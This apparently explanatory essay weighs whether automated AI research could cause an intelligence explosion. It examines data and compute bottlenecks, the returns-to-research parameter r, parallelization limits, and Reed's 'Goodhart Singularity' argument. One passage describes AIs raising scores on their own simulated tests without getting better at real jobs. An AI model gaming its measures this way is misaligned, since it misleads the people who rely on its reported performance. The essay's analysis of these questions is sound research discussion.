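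| Step | No delay | Every step 50% longer | Delay that grows by 50% per step | Three-month wait in every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 12 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 12 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 12 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12 | 3.1 |
| Total for 12 steps | 36 | 54 | 144 | 72 |

If every step takes 50% longer, the whole process takes 50% longer, but each step still takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Davidson expects this pattern. In the footnotes to the Forethought essay, going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI takes four months, and reaching superintelligence takes one more. A data problem lengthens these steps to six months and one and a half months, on the reasoning that the lack of human data would handicap both about equally.

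A delay that compounds can stop progress from accelerating. In the fourth column, the second step takes 1.5 times as long as it would have without the delay, the third takes 1.5², or 2.25, times as long, and so on. Without the delay, each step would take two-thirds as long as the one before. Two-thirds times 1.5 is 1, so with the delay every step takes the same time. If the delay grew any faster, progress would slow down.

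Data could cause this kind of delay if each generation of AI needed harder training tasks that took longer to carry out and check. Mechanize's engineers already spend most of their time on checking, and a task that takes an AI a month is slower to test than one that takes an hour. Better AIs might check tasks faster, though, and nobody has observed a superhuman system training its successor. Davidson's assumption of an equal handicap is reasonable, but no direct evidence supports it.

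If every step includes a fixed three-month wait, no step can take less than three months, and by the twelfth step almost all the time is spent waiting. Progress still ends up nearly five times as fast as it began, but it stops accelerating. At first, a fixed wait would be hard to distinguish from a delay that makes each step 50% longer. Six steps take about 51 months with the fixed wait and about 49 months with the 50% delay. After 12 steps, the totals are 72 and 54 months.

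In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why some waiting is likely. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. Training runs have the same limit because their steps have to happen in order.

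Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as accurate simulators and tools for coordinating teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion still hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. The fixed wait in the table has a similar effect.

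Some delays would get shorter as AI improved. More efficient methods shorten experiments. Developers could also keep improving one model through post-training instead of training each new one from scratch, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The same paper finds no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes would hold back an intelligence explosion.

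Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on where the data comes from. If AIs make it and programs check it, the delay depends mostly on compute and should shrink as software becomes more efficient. This case fits the model in which every step takes 50% longer. If every step needs months of expert recordings or real-world results, the model with a fixed wait fits better. Davidson expects AI research to need little data of that kind, because the companies can watch their AIs doing the real job every day.

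### If the gains from data stopped

The returns to research, r, provide another way to test the argument. Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Forethought gives examples in which the first doubling takes a month. With an r of 3, the next ones take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With an r of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in this slowing case, software would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, which Forethought compares to the current yearly pace of AI progress from all sources. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but not a period of very fast progress.

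Forethought reports Epoch AI's central estimates of r as 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for one measure of reinforcement learning, and 0.8 for computer chess. These estimates cover all software progress, including progress from better data.

The experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives a rough idea of data's share. Better text was worth a factor of 12.0, or about 3.6 doublings, and better recipes were worth a factor of 3.7, or about 1.9 doublings. Data therefore accounts for 3.6 of 5.5 doublings, or about 65%. Suppose that r is 2 and that all gains from data stop when AIs take over the research. Only 35% of the progress remains for the same effort:

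2 × 0.35 = 0.7

This lowers r from well above the threshold to below it. Moving the people or AIs who had worked on data to other research would give a one-time boost, but in this simple model it wouldn't raise r.

The calculation is only illustrative. An r of 2 is higher than most of Epoch AI's estimates, and the 65% comes from very small models that had only been pretrained. With an r of 3 the result would be 1.05, just above the threshold, and with an r of 1.4 it would be about 0.5.

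The most important assumption is that the gains from data stop completely. If half of them continued, r would still be about 1.35, down from 2. To keep r above 1, automated researchers would need to sustain about a quarter of the past gains from data. They could probably do that for a while, since agents already do much of this data work. Ho and Whitfill say in a note to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that an explosion is conceivable even if most software progress comes from better data.

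Better methods might also make up for part of the loss. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* points to recent changes in model design and a new optimizer called Muon, and suggests that progress on methods could speed up as the easy gains from data run out. Researchers may have had less reason to look for new methods while their data was easy to improve.

### Comparison with the limit on compute

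A shortage of chips could have much the same effect on r. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the effective research effort at a company like OpenAI, based on how it divides its spending between chips and staff. If AIs multiply the amount of thinking while the number of chips stays fixed, only the remaining third of the effort grows. An r of 2 then falls to about 0.67, almost the same as when the gains from data stop. With this correction, all their estimates of r fall below 1.

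Their formula still lets unlimited thinking speed up research without limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which Davidson wrote in 2025, considers stricter formulas in which it can't. A number called ρ (rho) measures how well thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative and both inputs count equally, unlimited thinking can speed up progress at most

2^(−1/ρ)

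times. A ρ of −1 gives a maximum of 2, −0.4 gives about 6, and −0.1 gives about 1,000. Studies of other industries put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, for a maximum of roughly 2 to 100.

Davidson expects AI research to be less limited than that, with a ρ between −0.2 and 0. The studies mostly measured what happens when factories hire more workers, whereas AIs would also become smarter and think faster. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic could reply that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs count, and that better software doesn't let the chips run more of those. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress hasn't slowed.

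The dispute is hard to settle with existing evidence. Ho and Whitfill cite a study which found that thinking could replace compute if small experiments were enough, but that the two were strong complements if researchers needed experiments at near-frontier scale.

Methods that help only at large scale add to the problem. Forethought uses figures from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate that the efficiency of language model training doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, as training runs grew. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled only about every 13 months, with almost all of that gain coming from the transformer. Davidson accepts that such an effect could halve r and might well prevent an intelligence explosion, but he counts it as a limit on compute rather than data.

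The same is true of data quantity. Training on more text takes more compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep multiplying its training text, however much text exists. An intelligence explosion would have to come from models learning more from each token. Researchers can reuse the same data when they test ways to do this.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that compute may not limit progress made through better data. A new set of RL environments can teach a model new skills without a larger pretraining run, so AIs might set off an intelligence explosion just by building better environments. Ho's evidence is that models improved a great deal over a year in which training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than new methods that depend on scale do.

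The escape is only partial, since practicing a task usually takes more compute than creating it. Filters may also matter less at the frontier. Forethought cites a paper in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until not filtering at all worked best.

Working around one limit also pushes a company towards the other. A company short of chips can buy or build better tasks, and a company short of expert data can use more chips to have its models think longer and write their own examples. An intelligence explosion is most at risk if chips and expert data run short together. The two illustrative cuts combined would reduce an r of 2 to about 0.23.

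Davidson and Ho agree more than their conclusions suggest. In 2025, after allowing for the limit on compute, Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year without new hardware. Ho leans against an explosion but gives about a 15% chance of software progress of that size.

### Whether other skills would follow

Even a very fast explosion might leave AIs with little ability outside AI research. Reed argues that most work other than programming has left no record of how people do it. Better sample efficiency can't help an AI learn from data that doesn't exist. Reed guesses that teaching models to program without the internet would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work, and thinks most other skills now lack comparable data.

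This argument shows that AIs would need new data, but not how much they would need. A new employee also arrives with no record of how the company works, and learns by watching, asking and trying. If AIs learned as quickly, they could start with general knowledge and collect the rest on the job. Reed agrees that working in the economy would supply the data, so the disagreement is about whether this would take months or many years.

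Simulation might provide the practice sooner, but Reed doubts it for two reasons. First, AIs that have never run a restaurant can't tell whether a simulated one resembles a real one. They could keep improving their scores on their own tests without getting better at the job, as Goodhart's law predicts for any measure that becomes a target. The essay's title, *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to this. Second, some of the missing information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product before they can buy it, an idea Reed associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

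The speech model did well on cloned children's voices but badly on real children, and the imitation websites made a model worse at using live ones. Both results support the worry about misleading tests. Each time, researchers found the problem by running a real-world test much smaller than the training set, so AIs may need regular access to the real world without needing to do most of their practice there.

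Hayek's point matters more for some jobs than others. An AI can learn to record an invoice correctly without knowing anyone's preferences, but it can't use a simulation to find out how voters will respond to a new candidate. Reed accepts programming as an exception, along with some legal and marketing work that AI companies themselves need.

Reed uses *Twilight Imperium*, a strategy board game that takes around 12 hours, to show that thinking alone is poor preparation for dealing with people. Reed spends weeks preparing for each game, and the plans fail within minutes because the other players do something unexpected. But a player who learned fast enough could do badly in the first few games and still win the tenth, and Davidson expects AIs to learn that fast.

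### Whether learning methods transfer

Davidson's reply to Reed depends on the difference between a trained model and a learning method. The method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered chess and Go, although a network trained to play chess is useless at Go. Researchers developed the transformer for text and then used it for speech, images and robots. People can learn algebra, although evolution shaped the way they learn long before anyone did algebra. AIs in a data centre might likewise invent a method for learning quickly from little data, and then use it on jobs they had never practised.

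These examples are good evidence that learning methods transfer. But AlphaZero's method needed a perfect simulator, which is one reason it didn't solve driving, and the transformer needed large amounts of new data in each field, such as recorded speech or robot demonstrations. So methods that need a lot of data have transferred many times, but there is no example yet of an artificial method that learns as efficiently as people do across many fields.

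The closest example is learning within a prompt, which is how Šnajdr and colleagues' model handled new languages and GPT-6 Astra handled unfamiliar puzzle games. These languages and games still resembled ones researchers could have used for training, and both had clear scores.

Reed also asks how AIs could recognize a good general learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. Davidson proposes testing methods on very different digital tasks. AIs would develop a method on mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it learned specialized accounting software, an online game or an old government computer system. Finally, they would try it on a few real-world jobs. A method that passed would deserve some trust, and AI companies could run most of these tests quickly. The approach would work less well for skills that no digital task resembles, or for skills where success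 takes years to judge.

### Collecting the data afterwards

Davidson thinks companies could collect the remaining data quickly if AIs learned as efficiently as people. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give AIs more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

Recording many people at once adds experience, but each recording still covers the same length of time. None of those 300 years would show how a decision turned out after five months. That hardly matters for a job like booking travel. For hiring, drug development or planning a building, AIs would have to find the outcomes in old records or wait for them. Some skills are also specific to one position, so an AI would have to learn them by following a particular person around, like an apprentice.

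Businesses may refuse to share their data, since their competitors could use an AI trained on it. Davidson suggests that AI companies could pay a business more for its data than the business would ever earn, or train a separate AI for that business alone. Separate AIs would learn more slowly than one trained on everybody's data.

A footnote in the Forethought essay shows how a sale could fail even though everyone would gain from it. Three companies, which supply bread, butter and cheese respectively, control the sandwich business and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data, the total rises to $9. If only two sell, the total is $5, but the third company takes $4 because it controls the one thing still missing. The two sellers then share $1, less than the $2 they made before, so no pair wants to sell first. If all three agree to sell, at least one gets $3 or less and would do better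 by holding out for $4. They would need a binding agreement to split the gains.

Competition could weaken this kind of resistance, because a company that used AI could undercut the ones that didn't. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AIs would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion. This is a guess about learning time, and it is least convincing where mistakes can kill people. Waymo's cars had to drive millions of miles to show that they were safe, and an AI that learned to drive in an afternoon would still need that kind of evidence.

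Reed concludes from the same difficulties that companies and governments with detailed records of real work may have more bargaining power than they realize, especially in Europe, which has few leading AI developers but a lot of industry. AI companies might respond by going into business themselves, for example by building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. They wouldn't need anyone's permission to use existing records, but they would have to build the factories before they could collect any data.
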